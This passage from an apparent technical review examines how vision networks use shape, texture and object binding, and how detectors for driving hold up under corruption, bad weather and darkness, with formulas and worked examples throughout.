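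The scoring gives partial credit. If the correct category comes first in a network's ranking of all 1,000, the image counts 1; if it comes second, the image counts 1/2, and so on. For N images in which the correct category has rank r_i,

sensitivity = (1/N) · Σ 1/r_i

With ranks of 1, 2 and 4 on three images, the sensitivity is (1 + ½ + ¼) / 3, or about 0.58. Kim and colleagues compute this separately for shape and texture, so a network that is poor at both can no longer be mistaken for one that is good at both. Texture preference is texture sensitivity divided by the sum of the two sensitivities. ResNet-50 scores 0.49, compared with 0.77 on the cue-conflict images.

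However, the two figures measure different things. REFINED-BIAS never makes shape and texture compete within an image, and it uses different categories for each. A value of 0.49 means that ResNet-50 recognises clean examples of shape and texture about equally well. It may still usually classify by texture when the two conflict, as the older test found.

Measuring sensitivity to shape and texture separately helps explain a puzzling result about adversarial training, in which engineers train a network on images with tiny alterations chosen to cause errors. This training raises shape bias on the cue-conflict test more than methods designed to make networks rely on shape, but Kim and colleagues found that it does not increase sensitivity to either cue. They also compared versions of ResNet-50 trained in different ways and found that the more accurate ones tended to be more sensitive to both shape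 and texture.

### Visual anagrams

None of these scores isolates the ability to use the arrangement of parts, which Baker and colleagues thought was missing. Doshi and colleagues tested this ability with visual anagrams, pairs of pictures made from the same 16 square pieces. For example, the pieces form a wolf in one order and an elephant in another. A diffusion model, which turns random noise into a picture in many small steps, makes both pictures at once. At each step, it computes one correction that makes the image more like a wolf and another that makes the rearranged image more like an elephant. It then puts the second correction back in the original order and adds the two.

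A network gets credit for a pair only if it labels both pictures correctly:

configural shape score = pairs with both pictures right / all pairs

With nine animal categories, random guessing would label both pictures in a pair correctly about 1.2% of the time (1/9 × 1/9). A network that ignored the order of the pieces would give both pictures the same label and fail the pair.

Doshi and colleagues tested 86 networks on 72 pairs. ResNet-50 solved 12 pairs (16.67%), and a vision transformer trained on labels solved 17 (23.61%). SigLIP, a transformer of the same design trained to match images with captions, solved 56 (77.78%). The two transformers have nearly the same accuracy on ImageNet, at 76.35% and 74.96%. The best networks approached the human score. Three BagNets solved between one and four pairs each, so networks probably do not pass the test by detecting the seams where pieces meet.

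The researchers then intervened inside DINOv2, a self-supervised transformer and the predecessor of DINOv3. The score dropped sharply when they let each patch in a middle layer draw information only from patches one or two steps away, but it hardly changed when they blocked only those nearby patches. The studies of boundary units lacked this kind of ablation evidence. The network's answers depend on comparisons between distant parts of the image, which Baker and colleagues' networks seemed unable to make.

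The test is small enough that one pair changes a network's score by 1.4 percentage points, and its images are computer-generated paintings of animals against plain backgrounds. Across the 86 networks, those with higher configural scores tended to be more accurate on noisy images (a correlation of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the cue-conflict score). But the top-ranked networks also differ from the rest in their training method and number of training images, so the correlation doesn't show that greater sensitivity to arrangement causes the robustness.

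### Training networks to use shape

Making texture uninformative during training might keep it from misleading a network. Geirhos and colleagues rendered each ImageNet photograph in the style of a painting chosen at random from a collection of 79,434, so that texture no longer indicated the object's category. Training on these images raised ResNet-50's shape bias from 22% to 81%. The resulting network also stayed more accurate than the standard one under every distortion they tried except blur.

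The gain in object detection is harder to attribute to shape. On the Pascal VOC benchmark, a detector built on the standard network had a mean average precision of 70.7. A detector built on the network trained only on repainted images scored 70.6, despite that network's high shape bias. The score rose to 75.1 only when Geirhos and colleagues trained the network on repainted and original photographs together and then fine-tuned it on the originals. Doshi and colleagues found that training on repainted images had little or no effect on the configural score. In one such network, they traced the decisions to small, texture-rich fragments of the image. This training seems to stop a network from relying on particular textures without making it learn how parts fit together.

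Lu, Thorat and colleagues (2025), in *Adopting a human developmental visual diet yields robust and shape-based AI vision*, imitated the way human sight matures. A newborn sees a blurred, faint and nearly colourless world, so their training images start out that way and sharpen over a simulated 25 years. To imitate weak contrast sensitivity, they split each image into spatial frequencies and delete those with power below a threshold:

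T = P_max · β · (1 − C) / max(t/λ, 1)

Here P_max is the power of the image's strongest frequency, C is human contrast sensitivity at age t on a scale from 0 to 1, and β and λ are settings the researchers choose. The threshold falls as the simulated child grows and reaches zero when C reaches 1. The images therefore show strong, coarse structure from the start and gain faint detail later.

In a ResNet-50 trained on 1.5 million images, the strongest version of this schedule raised shape bias from 0.34 to 0.90. A balanced version reached 0.83 but lowered accuracy by 4.3 percentage points, while a mild one reached 0.70 with accuracy about two points above the baseline. Contrast development had the largest effect, giving a shape bias of 0.73 on its own, compared with 0.41 for blur alone. Shuffling the same degradations in time produced a weaker shape bias.

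Besides the cue-conflict score, Lu and colleagues used scenes whose elements, such as trees or buildings, together form the outline of an unrelated object. The baseline ResNet-50 named the hidden shape in 8.71% of cases, a network trained on repainted images in 14.32%, and the strongest developmental version in 36.21%, which still leaves almost two-thirds of the shapes unrecognised. The low result for the network trained on repainted images led them to warn that a high shape-bias score need not mean shape-based vision.

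At high levels of noise, blur and simulated bad weather, the balanced network was about twice as accurate as the baseline. Some of the improvement under blur may come from training on blurred images, but the network had not trained on noise or snow. Separate tests of blur, contrast and colour development showed that contrast contributed most to both robustness and shape bias. However, the same training could have produced both effects without one causing the other.

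Relying more on shape can improve accuracy on some tasks and reduce it on others. In *Quantifying and Inducing Shape Bias in CNNs via Max-Pool Dilation*, Sawada, Iwata and Okuda (2026) compared a standard convolutional network with a version whose filters cover a wider area, which favours shape. Accuracy rose by 3.1 percentage points on sketches and 1.1 on traffic signs, but fell by 26.5 on dog breeds, which often differ in their coats. A driving system has to recognise traffic signs and pedestrians, but it also has to tell road from gravel or wet grass, and the surface may be the best clue for that.

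### Shape and texture in street scenes

Nearly all of this evidence comes from networks that give one label to a whole image. Heinert, Gottwald and colleagues (2025), in *Shape Bias and Robustness Evaluation via Cue Decomposition*, extended the question to segmentation. They tested 43 classification networks and 23 segmentation networks on two versions of each image. For the shape version, they used a smoothing process that spreads colour along edges but hardly across them, so surfaces turn plain and outlines remain. For the texture version, they divided the image into irregular cells and filled each one with content from a random place in the same image.

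If Q_S is a network's score on the shape versions and Q_T its score on the texture versions, then

cue-decomposition shape bias = (Q_S/s) / (Q_S/s + Q_T/t)

where s and t are the averages of Q_S and Q_T over all the networks in the comparison. Because of this scaling, a result below 0.5 means that a network leans towards texture more than its peers do, which is a weaker claim than saying that it mostly uses texture.

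On Cityscapes, a collection of street scenes with 19 labelled classes, the transformers reported in detail scored between 0.57 and 0.65, and the convolutional networks between 0.37 and 0.48. On ADE20k, a collection of more varied indoor and outdoor scenes, the two groups' scores overlapped. Judging by the raw scores, every network depends heavily on both cues. SegFormer, a transformer, had an average overlap with the true regions of 0.82 on the original Cityscapes scenes, 0.39 on the shape versions and 0.40 on the texture versions. The corresponding figures for PSPNet, a convolutional network, were 0.78, 0.15 and 0.37.

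For classification, a network's average performance on the shape and texture versions predicted its robustness to image corruption, with a rank correlation of 0.95. For segmentation, performance on the shape versions predicted robustness better than performance on the texture versions. On Cityscapes, the rank correlations were 0.76 for shape and 0.53 for texture. This is consistent with the task, since a segmentation network has to locate a region's boundary as well as label the region.

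Heinert and colleagues' classification results are also nearly the opposite of Burgert and colleagues'. A ResNet-101, a deeper relative of ResNet-50, was right on 85% of the texture versions and only 33% of the shape versions. Burgert and colleagues' ResNet-50 coped far better with smoothed texture than with small shuffled pieces. The cells and the pieces were both about 40 pixels across. The studies used different networks and photographs, but they also removed shape and texture differently. Heinert and colleagues smoothed their images much more heavily, and their results depended on the method of shuffling. Average accuracy over their 43 networks was 85% with irregular cells, 69% with small square pieces and 34% with diamonds.

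No one has established whether networks rely more on texture or shape in general, because the answer depends on how experimenters remove each cue and how much of it they remove. Convolutional networks are biased towards texture on cue-conflict images, but that claim is too broad for ordinary photographs. There is stronger evidence that networks rely heavily on local cues, many of which are pieces of contour, because it comes from BagNets, scrambled silhouettes and both kinds of shuffling. Networks also differ widely in how well they use the overall arrangement of parts, even when their ImageNet accuracy is the same. Engineers choosing a network for a vehicle would have to measure this ability directly, because they cannot infer it from the network's architecture or benchmark accuracy.

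## Does a network represent which parts belong to the same object?

Suppose two pedestrians are standing close together at a kerb. The one in a red coat is waiting, and the one in a blue coat has put one foot in the road. A network could detect people, legs, a red coat, a blue coat and a foot in the road without representing whose foot it is. Psychologists call this the binding problem. A driving system that gets it wrong may draw one box around both people, or assign the moving leg to the person who is standing still. Tracking the same person from frame to frame is an additional task.

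*Formalizing the Binding Problem* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the problem with two lists, one of the features in a scene and one of its objects, where each object is a combination of features. A red circle beside a blue square has the same feature list as a blue circle beside a red square, but a different object list. The object list therefore determines the feature list, but not the other way round.

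Some cognitive scientists have argued that vision transformers cannot bind features into objects. Li, Salehi and colleagues (2025) review their reasons in *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* One is that these networks have no mechanism for grouping features flexibly. Another is that they are feed-forward, so information passes through the layers only once and the network cannot refine a first grouping. A third is that they compute with patterns of activity and have no symbols for "this person" and "that person".

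These arguments do not rule out that a network learns to bind parts into objects because doing so reduces its training error. An attention layer already compares every patch with every other, and a shoe is easier to interpret if the network has linked it to the right trousers.

### A question about pairs of patches

Li and colleagues looked for such a signal by asking whether two patches belong to the same object. They used ADE20K, which has a mask for each object, and divided every image into 1,369 patches. They froze a network, took the vectors x and y of two patches from one of its layers, and trained a quadratic probe:

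P(same object) = σ(xᵀWy + b)

The matrix W weights each product of an entry in x and an entry in y, b shifts the total, and σ converts the result into a number between 0 and 1. W is symmetric, so swapping the two patches does not change the output.

To see why the probe multiplies, suppose one entry in each patch's vector is +1 on the pedestrian in red and −1 on the pedestrian in blue. Adding the entries for two patches gives +2 for a red pair, −2 for a blue pair and 0 for a mixed pair, so no single cut-off separates "same" from "different". Multiplying them gives +1, +1 and −1, so a cut-off at 0 separates them. In DINOv2-Large, the quadratic probe was much more accurate than a linear probe, which can only add.

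Most pairs of patches come from different objects, so a probe that always predicted "different" would be right 72.6% of the time. The last column of the table is calculated from the reported accuracies.

| Network | What it trained on | Best accuracy | Share of the 72.6% baseline's errors removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | Matching altered views of an image | 90.2% | 64% |
| Vision transformer | ImageNet labels | 84.2% | 42% |
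| CLIP | Matching images with captions | 82.9% | 38% |
| Masked autoencoder | Reconstructing hidden patches | 76.3% | 14% |

Li and colleagues conclude that training produces binding, because networks with similar architectures differ so much. However, the 72.6% baseline is easy to beat. A rule that only thresholds the distance between the two patches' vectors reached 77.16%, which is above the masked autoencoder's score and less than six points below CLIP's.

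A network could also do well by recognising classes, since a patch of dog and a patch of chair must belong to different objects. The quadratic probe beat a probe that first assigned each patch to a class, which suggests that the vectors contain information more specific than class. Li and colleagues then made a test image with two identical red cars, a red car of another make and a red boat. In DINOv2-Large, the early layers linked patches with similar surfaces, and the middle layers linked patches of the same car. In later layers, the probe increasingly treated all the red cars as one object.

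Identical patches at different positions differ only in the position vectors that the network adds at the start. If those were also the same, both patches would have the same queries, keys and values, and attention would give them the same output. Li and colleagues found that a patch's position becomes harder to read from its vector at around layer 21 of 24, which may explain why the network stops distinguishing one car from another.

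To test whether the signal matters, the researchers shuffled the part of each patch's vector that the probe uses at layer 18 among the patches of the image, then retrained a simple segmentation layer. The overlap between its predicted regions and the true ones fell from 44.14% to 39.20% for labeling classes, and from 35.14% to 28.19% for separating individual objects. The shuffling also raised the network's error on its original training task. When the researchers instead used the true masks to give every patch of an object that object's average signal, the score for separating individual objects rose from the original 35.14% to 37.02%.

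This is better evidence than a probe's accuracy alone, but Li and colleagues caution that they have not shown a causal link between binding and performance on later tasks. They assume that the probe separates binding cleanly from other features. If the shuffled part also contained some information about colour or texture, moving it to the wrong patches would lower the segmentation scores whether or not the network used binding.

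### How far the signal reaches

Two patches from the same object are usually close together, so a probe can score well overall while failing on distant ones. Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, a preprint by a single independent researcher, measured how the probe's answer changes with distance. For two patches of the same object that are d patches apart, the results fit

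P(same | d) = a · exp(−d/λ) + c

where λ sets how quickly the signal fades and c is the level at which it settles. In DINOv3 on COCO photographs, the probability fell from 0.69 for the nearest patches to 0.44 beyond fifteen patches, with λ about 5.5 and c about 0.43.

Consider a long lorry, seen from the side, that spans 26 patches. The value of a follows by arithmetic from the nearest group of patches. Suppose that this group covers distances from 0 to 3 patches, as it does in Singal's ADE20K results, and that 1.5 is a fair average. Then

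a ≈ (0.69 − 0.43) / exp(−1.5/5.5) ≈ 0.26 / 0.76 ≈ 0.34

and the formula gives these estimates:

- two patches on the cab door, d = 2: 0.34 × 0.70 + 0.43 ≈ 0.67
- the cab and the front of the trailer, d = 8: 0.34 × 0.23 + 0.43 ≈ 0.51
- the cab and the tail lights, d = 25: 0.34 × 0.01 + 0.43 ≈ 0.43

The probe will therefore probably assign the lorry's cab and tail lights to different objects. Software could still recover the whole lorry by following links between neighbouring patches, but if the probe wrongly linked two pedestrians whose sleeves touch, the same procedure would merge them into one object.

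On ADE20K, accuracy on pairs of patches from the same object fell from 97.5% for objects of 2 to 4 patches to 61.6% for those of 64 or more. Distance explains most of this decline, because large objects contain more pairs of patches that are far apart. When Singal compared patches the same distance apart, the probabilities were nearly the same for objects of all sizes.

Singal acknowledges that some decay is expected, since nearby patches tend to have similar features. The decay appeared with three kinds of probe, but its size depended on the probe. In DINOv3, the drop from near to far pairs ranged from 0.19 to 0.44. λ also changes with how the distances are grouped, so the lorry figures are rough. DINOv2's results on visual anagrams show that a weak same-object signal does not mean a network ignores distant parts.

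The most important result for the two pedestrians is that the probe correctly separated patches from two objects of the same class 12 to 13 percentage points less often than patches from objects of different classes. The gap stayed about the same when Singal matched the pairs for distance or object size. A simple measure of similarity between the vectors had a gap of only 4.8 to 6.0 points, so resemblance between the features explains less than half of the probe's gap. On COCO, the probe's gap was 10.5 points overall but 27.8 points for objects smaller than 24 patches. With 16-pixel patches, a pedestrian 48 pixels wide and 128 pixels tall covers 24 patches, so many pedestrians in a street scene would be smaller than that.

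Partial occlusion, as when a parked car hides someone's legs, had no such effect. Partly hidden objects at first seemed to bind 8 to 10 points better than fully visible ones, but they also tended to be larger and nearer the centre of the image. After Singal matched the objects for size, the difference was 0.3 points in DINOv3 and −1.3 points in DINOv2.

Huang and colleagues, by contrast, found that occlusion weakens binding. In computer-generated scenes of simple solids, they lowered the camera so that the objects overlapped more. The share of binding information that their probe recovered from DINOv2-Large fell from 58.7% to 45.0%, though lowering the camera also changes how the objects look, apart from any overlap. Singal asked whether two visible patches belong together, whereas Huang and colleagues asked which combinations of colour and shape were present, using vectors that summarise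 the whole image. Singal's null result therefore doesn't show that networks handle hidden pedestrians well in general.

### Telling one individual from another

An object's outline is one cue to which patches belong together. In *I Walk the Line*, Tartaglini and Lepori (2026) trained same-object probes on images of two identical coloured blobs, so colour and texture could not distinguish one blob from the other. They then broke the outlines by rotating the patches or rearranging them within each blob. The probes were regularly more accurate on the intact blobs, but still did far better than chance on the scrambled ones. Continuity of outline was therefore only one of the cues.

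An attention layer compares patches in several parallel units called heads. Tartaglini and Lepori found heads, mostly in the first four layers, that link neighbouring patches more strongly when a curve continues from one to the next. Ablating the five most sensitive heads often reduced the probe's accuracy more on intact blobs than on scrambled ones. This connects the boundary information in early layers to binding, at least in simple artificial images. It is unknown how much continuity contributes in photographs, where colour, texture and distance also help.

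*Objects as Addresses* (2026) describes a stricter test of whether networks distinguish individual objects. The two patches in each pair came from either one object or two objects of the same category in the same image. For each distance and direction between patches, the researchers used equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs. The score is the chance that a randomly chosen same-object pair ranks above a randomly chosen different-object pair, so guessing gives 0.5. Without this balancing, distance alone scored 0.79 on COCO.

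With the matching, similarity between the patches' vectors scored only 0.55 to 0.63 across eight networks, while comparisons inside selected attention heads scored 0.62 to 0.81. The masked autoencoder had the highest attention score of the eight on the main test set. It apparently separates individuals in its attention heads, even though Li and colleagues' probe found little binding in its patch vectors.

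These heads seem to work by directing all the patches of one individual to read from the same region. If A_ij is the share of its attention that patch i gives to patch j, and p_j is the position of patch j, the average position from which patch i reads is

μ_i = Σ_j A_ij p_j

The researchers call this the patch's address. In one head of DINOv2, the addresses distinguished pairs of different body parts on one person from pairs of the same part on two people with a score of 0.935, compared with 0.651 for similarity between the patches' vectors. When they pasted identical copies of a zebra into a scene, each copy had its own address, which moved when the copy moved.

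### Slot attention

Instead of hoping that binding emerges from training, engineers can build it into the network. The best-known way is slot attention, which Locatello and colleagues introduced in 2020, and research on such designs is called object-centric learning. The network has a small set of vectors called slots, typically seven for photographs according to Singh, Schaub-Meyer and Roth (2026), in *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*. Leaving out some learned scaling, the share of patch j that goes to slot i is

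share_ij = exp(s_i · h_j) / Σ_m exp(s_m · h_j)

where s_i is the slot's vector, h_j is the patch's vector, and the sum runs over all the slots. The shares of each patch therefore add up to 1, so one slot can gain a larger share only if the others lose some. With two slots whose match scores for a patch are 2 and 0, the first gets e²/(e² + 1), or 88% of the patch, and the second gets 12%. In ordinary attention, the shares add up over the patches instead, so two queries can both draw heavily on the same patch.

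Each slot then gathers information from the patches in proportion to its shares, and a small recurrent network updates the slot's vector. This process repeats several times, providing refinement that a single feed-forward pass lacks. No slot is reserved for a particular type of object, so any slot can represent a pedestrian or a lorry (*Object Learning and Robust 3D Reconstruction*, 2025). Training usually requires the network to reconstruct the image, or another network's features, from the slots alone.

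Segmentation networks, which learn from example masks, have separated objects better than slot networks. *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* (Rubinstein, Prabhu and colleagues, 2025) compared the two on artificial scenes with 11 to 23 objects. The best slot network's masks had an average overlap with the true objects of 29.9%. Two segmentation networks, HQES and Segment Anything, scored 63.8% and 69.7% without any training on those scenes. The segmentation networks had one advantage, because slot networks learn to separate objects without masks. Still, an engineer who has masks to train on has good reason to prefer segmentation. Segmentation networks also handle a varying number of objects, whereas a network with seven slots cannot give each of a dozen people at a crossing a separate representation.

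A pretrained transformer can also separate repeated objects better than a slot network. *Objects as Addresses* grouped patches using the part of each query that selects a region to read from. On 1,587 COCO images, this grouping scored 0.615 on a measure of agreement with the true individual objects, where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.356 for the slot network SPOT and 0.289 for grouping DINOv2's final-layer features. The measure covers only patches that belong to labelled objects, and the paper reports that the method draws imperfect object boundaries and fragments the background.

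Slots might still help with reasoning about a scene after the network has separated its objects. Singh and colleagues connected different vision networks to language models and asked questions about images. On one set of questions, the larger language model's accuracy was 61.83% with DINOv2's 196 patch vectors, 58.28% with the best slot network, and 40.32% with random noise in place of the image. DINOv2 was ahead on nearly all the tests, but the slot network came fairly close while giving the language model only seven vectors.

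*Are Object-Centric Representations Better At Compositional Generalization?* (Kapl, Mamaghan and colleagues, 2026) tested networks on questions about new combinations of familiar properties, such as a blue cube after training on red cubes and blue spheres. On one set of artificial scenes with training of medium difficulty, a small question-answering network answered 58.8% of questions correctly with DINOv2's features and 71.1% with slots. With a larger question-answering network, the advantage shrank to 3 points, and with the most varied training data DINOv2's features did better. On the other two sets of scenes, slots never gained more than 1.6 points. Slots seem most helpful when training data or computing power is limited, and it is uncertain whether that advantage would hold for photographs of streets.

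### When readable information goes unused

Even an accurate same-object probe leaves open whether the network uses the information. Huang and colleagues measured how much there is to read with

share of binding information = 1 − H(O | Z) / H(O)

where H(O) is the uncertainty, in bits, about which objects are in an image, and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains once the probe has the network's representation Z. They made images with 18 objects, each combining one of eight colours with one of eight shapes, for which H(O) was 39.9 bits. A probe on all of DINOv2-Large's final patch vectors left 3.1 bits, so it recovered 1 − 3.1/39.9, or about 92% of the binding information. The best probe on the single vector that summarises the image recovered 48.5%. A system that receives only the summary would thus lose much of the information about which colour goes with which shape.

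The choice of probe also affects the result. On the same summary vector, a linear probe recovered only 14.3%. A poor score can therefore mean that the probe has the wrong form or that the researchers applied it in the wrong place, as the masked autoencoder's results suggest. Huang and colleagues warn that a good score can also mislead, because a probe may recover information that the network's later stages cannot access.

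They also describe binding failures in systems that answer questions about images. In earlier work by other researchers, one such system was given a grid of patterns and reported a triangle with an X inside, combining shapes from two neighbouring squares. Such errors became much less common when the researchers supplied each square as a separate image. The failures show that good probe results for vision transformers in general don't guarantee that a system built on one will assign features to the right object. They don't prove that the information was present and unused, because Huang and colleagues probed different systems.

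*Objects as Addresses* tested directly whether DINOv2 uses the signal by changing it. In 215 COCO scenes, the experiment replaced the region-selecting part of the query for a patch on one person with the corresponding part from another person's patch. The head's attention shifted from the first person to the second, while random changes of the same size left it mostly where it was. Later heads that separate individuals responded to the edit but still favoured the first person. The edit therefore controlled where one head read from but did not change which person the network as a whole associated with the patch.

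A comparable experiment for the pedestrians at the kerb would disrupt the same-object signal in a working pedestrian detector and count how often the detector then drew one box around two people. Disrupting other features equally would show whether any increase came from losing the same-object signal or from general damage to the network.

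## How far does recognition hold when conditions differ from the training data?

Training and test images usually come from the same collection, so a cue that works in nearly all of them looks as good as one that works everywhere. Researchers call a cue a shortcut if it fails on images from elsewhere. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (2020) describes the standard example, a network that recognizes cows by the grass around them. Such a network can score well because most photographs of cows show them on grass, but it may miss a cow on a beach.

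### Why a shortcut pays

Suppose a network has to tell cows from camels, and 95% of the training images show the animal on its usual background, grass for cows and sand for camels. If p is the share of images with the usual background, then

average error = p · e_usual + (1 − p) · e_unusual

where e_usual and e_unusual are the error rates on the two kinds of image. A rule that looks only at the background is always right on the usual background and always wrong otherwise, so its average error is 0.05. A rule that uses the animal's shape and is wrong 10% of the time everywhere has an average error of 0.10, so training favours the background rule. On a coast where half the cows stand on sand, the background rule's error rises to 0.50 while the shape rule's stays at 0.10. A test set from the original collection would have ranked the two rules the wrong way round.

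Real networks combine several cues, so they rarely fail this completely, but a commercial image-recognition service did fail to recognise a cow on a beach. Beery, Van Horn and Perona (2018) report in *Recognition in Terra Incognita* that the service labelled a cow in an alpine pasture "cow" with a confidence of 0.99. For the cow on the beach, its top five labels included "water" and "beach" but no animal.

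Beery and colleagues then measured the effect with camera traps, cameras that biologists leave in one spot to photograph passing wildlife. Each camera's background hardly changes, and no photographer chooses the framing. The researchers trained a convolutional network on images from ten places in the American Southwest, then tested it on images taken at the same places on other days and at nine new places. It mislabelled 19% of the images from familiar places and 41% of those from new places. Both sets had a similar mix of species, so that probably doesn't explain the difference.

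Cropping each image to a box around the animal removed most of the background and more than halved the error rates, to 8% at places in the training data and 20% at new places. The error rate was still 2.4 times as high at new places. The boxes contain some background, but lighting, camera type and camera angle also differ between places, so reliance on familiar backgrounds can't fully explain the gap.

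This weakness persists. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026) warns that networks which identify individual animals can still score well by memorising the habitat, and that few benchmarks check for this. Its tests include replacing the jaguar with a black silhouette and removing everything except the jaguar. Engineers could run similar tests on images of pedestrians. If a detector still reports a person after they replace her with road, it is responding to the crossing or the pavement.

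### Corruptions, poses and cluttered rooms

Researchers test whether recognition holds under new conditions by changing test images in ways that leave the right answer unchanged. The usual benchmark for this is ImageNet-C, which Hendrycks and Dietterich introduced in 2019. It adds noise, blur, simulated weather and digital artefacts to ImageNet's validation photographs at five strengths. Many networks that did well on the clean photographs did poorly on the corrupted ones.

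In *Strike (with) a Pose*, Alcorn, Li and colleagues (2018) rendered three-dimensional models of familiar objects in different orientations. Networks that readily recognised the objects in their usual poses misclassified 97% of the possible poses, and a slight turn could be enough to cause an error. Different networks often failed on the same poses. Of the poses that the convolutional network Inception-v3 misclassified, 99.4% also fooled ResNet-50, and 75.5% fooled YOLOv3, an object detector trained on a different collection. Adding a second network as a check would therefore have caught few of these errors.

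The 97% figure gives every pose equal weight, including views a driver would almost never see. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) treats the experiment as a borderline case between distribution shift and deliberate attack, because the search for poses the network misclassifies can use the network's own weights. But lorries overturn and cyclists fall, and a vehicle's ability to recognise what is in front of it matters most in such situations.

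ObjectNet, a set of photographs of household objects at odd angles and in odd places, combines several changes. *Contemplating real-world object classification* (2021) reanalysed it by giving three ImageNet networks only the area inside a box around each object instead of the whole scene. Accuracy rose by about 20 to 30%. This suggests that clutter, rather than the object's pose, caused much of the original failure, which agrees with the camera-trap results. In a driving system, the detector has to find the box itself.

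### Networks trained on billions of images

These early results come from networks trained mostly on ImageNet's 1.3 million photographs. Many later networks were trained on hundreds of millions or billions of web images, including many that are blurred, noisy or badly compressed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) argue in *LAION-C* that a high score on ImageNet-C may now show only that a network's training data contained the same corruptions. They easily found images with these corruptions in LAION, a huge public collection of web images.

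One benchmark tests recognition on more than 130,000 images in 16 categories, using six distortions that are rare on the web, such as rebuilding a photograph from tiny unrelated pictures or covering it with stickers. A large transformer trained on LAION, a dataset of web images, correctly classified 99.8% of undistorted photographs. Its accuracy fell to 88.2% when the brightness alternated in a checkerboard pattern, 45.2% on the mosaics and 24.6% with stickers. After further training on the distortions, it reached 97.8%, 80.6% and 67.4% respectively, so the distorted images still contained enough information to classify many more of them than the model did at first.

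People also found the distorted images hard to recognize. Li and colleagues tested 19 people and compared the best of them with the best of 58 networks. The two did about equally well on three distortions, and the network did much better on the other three. In similar experiments a few years earlier, people had done much better than networks.

The networks did not fail on the same images as people, however. Li and colleagues measured this with error consistency:

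κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

where two observers agree on an image if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose a person and a network are each right 80% of the time. By chance they would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of images. If they actually agree on 80%, κ is 0.12 / 0.32, or about 0.38. The measured values ranged from 0 to 0.4. A safety driver therefore can't assume that the network will have trouble only in scenes that look difficult to her.

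Li and colleagues take the results as reassuring evidence that the best networks handle unexpected input better than before. They also think the networks probably use background pixels, so scale has not removed that shortcut. None of the six distortions shows an object from a new angle, so they don't test the failures on unusual poses.

### Detectors that have only seen clear days

In *How Reliable Are Object Detection Models Beyond Clear Weather?*, Mahin, Das and colleagues (2026) trained five object detectors on 12,424 clear daytime images from BDD100K, a collection of footage from cars. They then tested them in fog, rain, snow and darkness on images from another collection, ACDC. Three were versions of YOLO, a fast detector that finds objects in one pass. The others were Faster R-CNN, which proposes regions and then classifies them, and DETR, a transformer.

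The table shows how far average precision falls from the clear-weather score. A box counts as correct if its overlap is at least 0.5. Each range runs from the least affected detector to the most affected.

| | Fog | Rain | Snow | Night |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cars | 0–11% | 6–15% | under 1% | 22–34% |
| People | 9–13% | 21–27% | 1–11% | 35–49% |
| Buses | 0% | 51–68% | 45–66% | 77–88% |
| Trucks | 0–12% | 2–39% | 24–40% | 73–91% |
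| Average of the four classes | 0–3% | 19–35% | 16–24% | 50–63% |

The overall loss of accuracy at night looks larger than the evidence supports, because the average gives each class equal weight even though the night images contain only 57 buses and 22 trucks, compared with 2,000 cars and 829 people. For YOLO11m, the most accurate detector in clear weather, the overall loss was 54%, but it would be 27% if the average included only cars and people.

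Detection was worse for people than for cars in every condition. YOLO11m found 76% of the cars in clear daylight and 60% at night, but only 55% of the people in daylight and 36% at night. Precision for people hardly changed, at 75% in daylight and 74% at night, so the detector's main failing at night was missing people. The study doesn't treat cyclists as a separate class, so it can't show whether they are detected more or less reliably than pedestrians.

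Mahin and colleagues deliberately excluded bad weather and darkness from the training data. A company that builds a driving system would include both, so the results show how much performance drops when a condition is left out of training, not how a commercial car performs at night. The clear test images also have more labelled cars than the ACDC images, about eleven each compared with four or five. A test on clear daytime images from ACDC would have separated the effect of the weather from the effect of changing collections, but the study doesn't include one.

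Faster R-CNN kept the most of its clear-weather score, an average of 80%, compared with 73–75% for the YOLO detectors. It was still less accurate in bad conditions than YOLO11m, which started from a higher score. DETR kept the least, but its average precision was only 0.28 in clear weather, which suggests that the shared training settings didn't suit it. Its result is therefore a poor basis for conclusions about transformers.

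### Good calibration with missing pedestrians

Mahin and colleagues also measured whether the detectors' confidence matched their accuracy. They sorted the boxes into bins by confidence and computed the expected calibration error:

ECE = Σ_m (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|

Here B_m is the set of boxes in bin m, N is the total number of boxes, acc is the share of boxes in the bin that are correct, and conf is the average confidence of all boxes in the bin. The YOLO detectors' calibration error was between 0.01 and 0.02 in every condition, and slightly lower in bad conditions than in clear ones. Faster R-CNN's error rose from 0.20 in clear weather to 0.28 in rain, and DETR's rose from 0.44 to 0.58 at night.

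Calibration error is calculated only from the boxes that a detector draws, so a pedestrian the detector misses doesn't add to it. YOLO11m had a low calibration error of 0.014 at night but missed nearly two-thirds of the people.

Large numbers of low-confidence detections can also hide errors among the high-confidence ones. Suppose a detector draws 900 boxes with a confidence of 0.01, all wrong, and 100 boxes with a confidence of 0.9, of which 70 are right. The calibration error is only 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.029, even though 30% of the high-confidence boxes are wrong instead of the expected 10%. A low calibration error is therefore weak evidence that the system would slow down when it should.

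### Distance, rain and darkness

Average precision also doesn't measure the distance at which a detector loses an object. In *Perception Characteristics Distance*, Jiang, Shi and colleagues (2025) measured this distance on a test road in Virginia that can produce artificial rain. Their dataset, SensorRainFall, has 1,231 images of a red saloon car and a dummy pedestrian at distances from 4 to 250 metres, in four conditions: a clear day, a rainy day, a rainy night, and a rainy night with streetlights.

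For each image, they multiplied the detector's confidence by the overlap between its box and the true one. This score y falls with distance x, and it also varies between images taken at nearly the same distance. They fitted a curve μ(x) to the average score and estimated the spread σ(x) separately for stretches of road where it differed. The reliable distance is then

max { x : P(y > y_min) > p_min }

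or the farthest point at which the score is still likely enough to exceed a chosen minimum. If the scores follow a bell curve, P(y > y_min) = Φ((μ − y_min) / σ), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

The formula penalises unstable detection as well as weak detection. If the minimum score is 0.5 and the required probability is 0.7, an average score of 0.6 with a spread of 0.1 gives Φ(1) = 0.84, which passes. The same average with a spread of 0.4 gives Φ(0.25) = 0.60, which fails because the detection varies too much for a braking system to rely on.

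Jiang and colleagues averaged the reliable distance over many pairs of thresholds. These are the results in metres for five detectors, which they used without any training on the new images:

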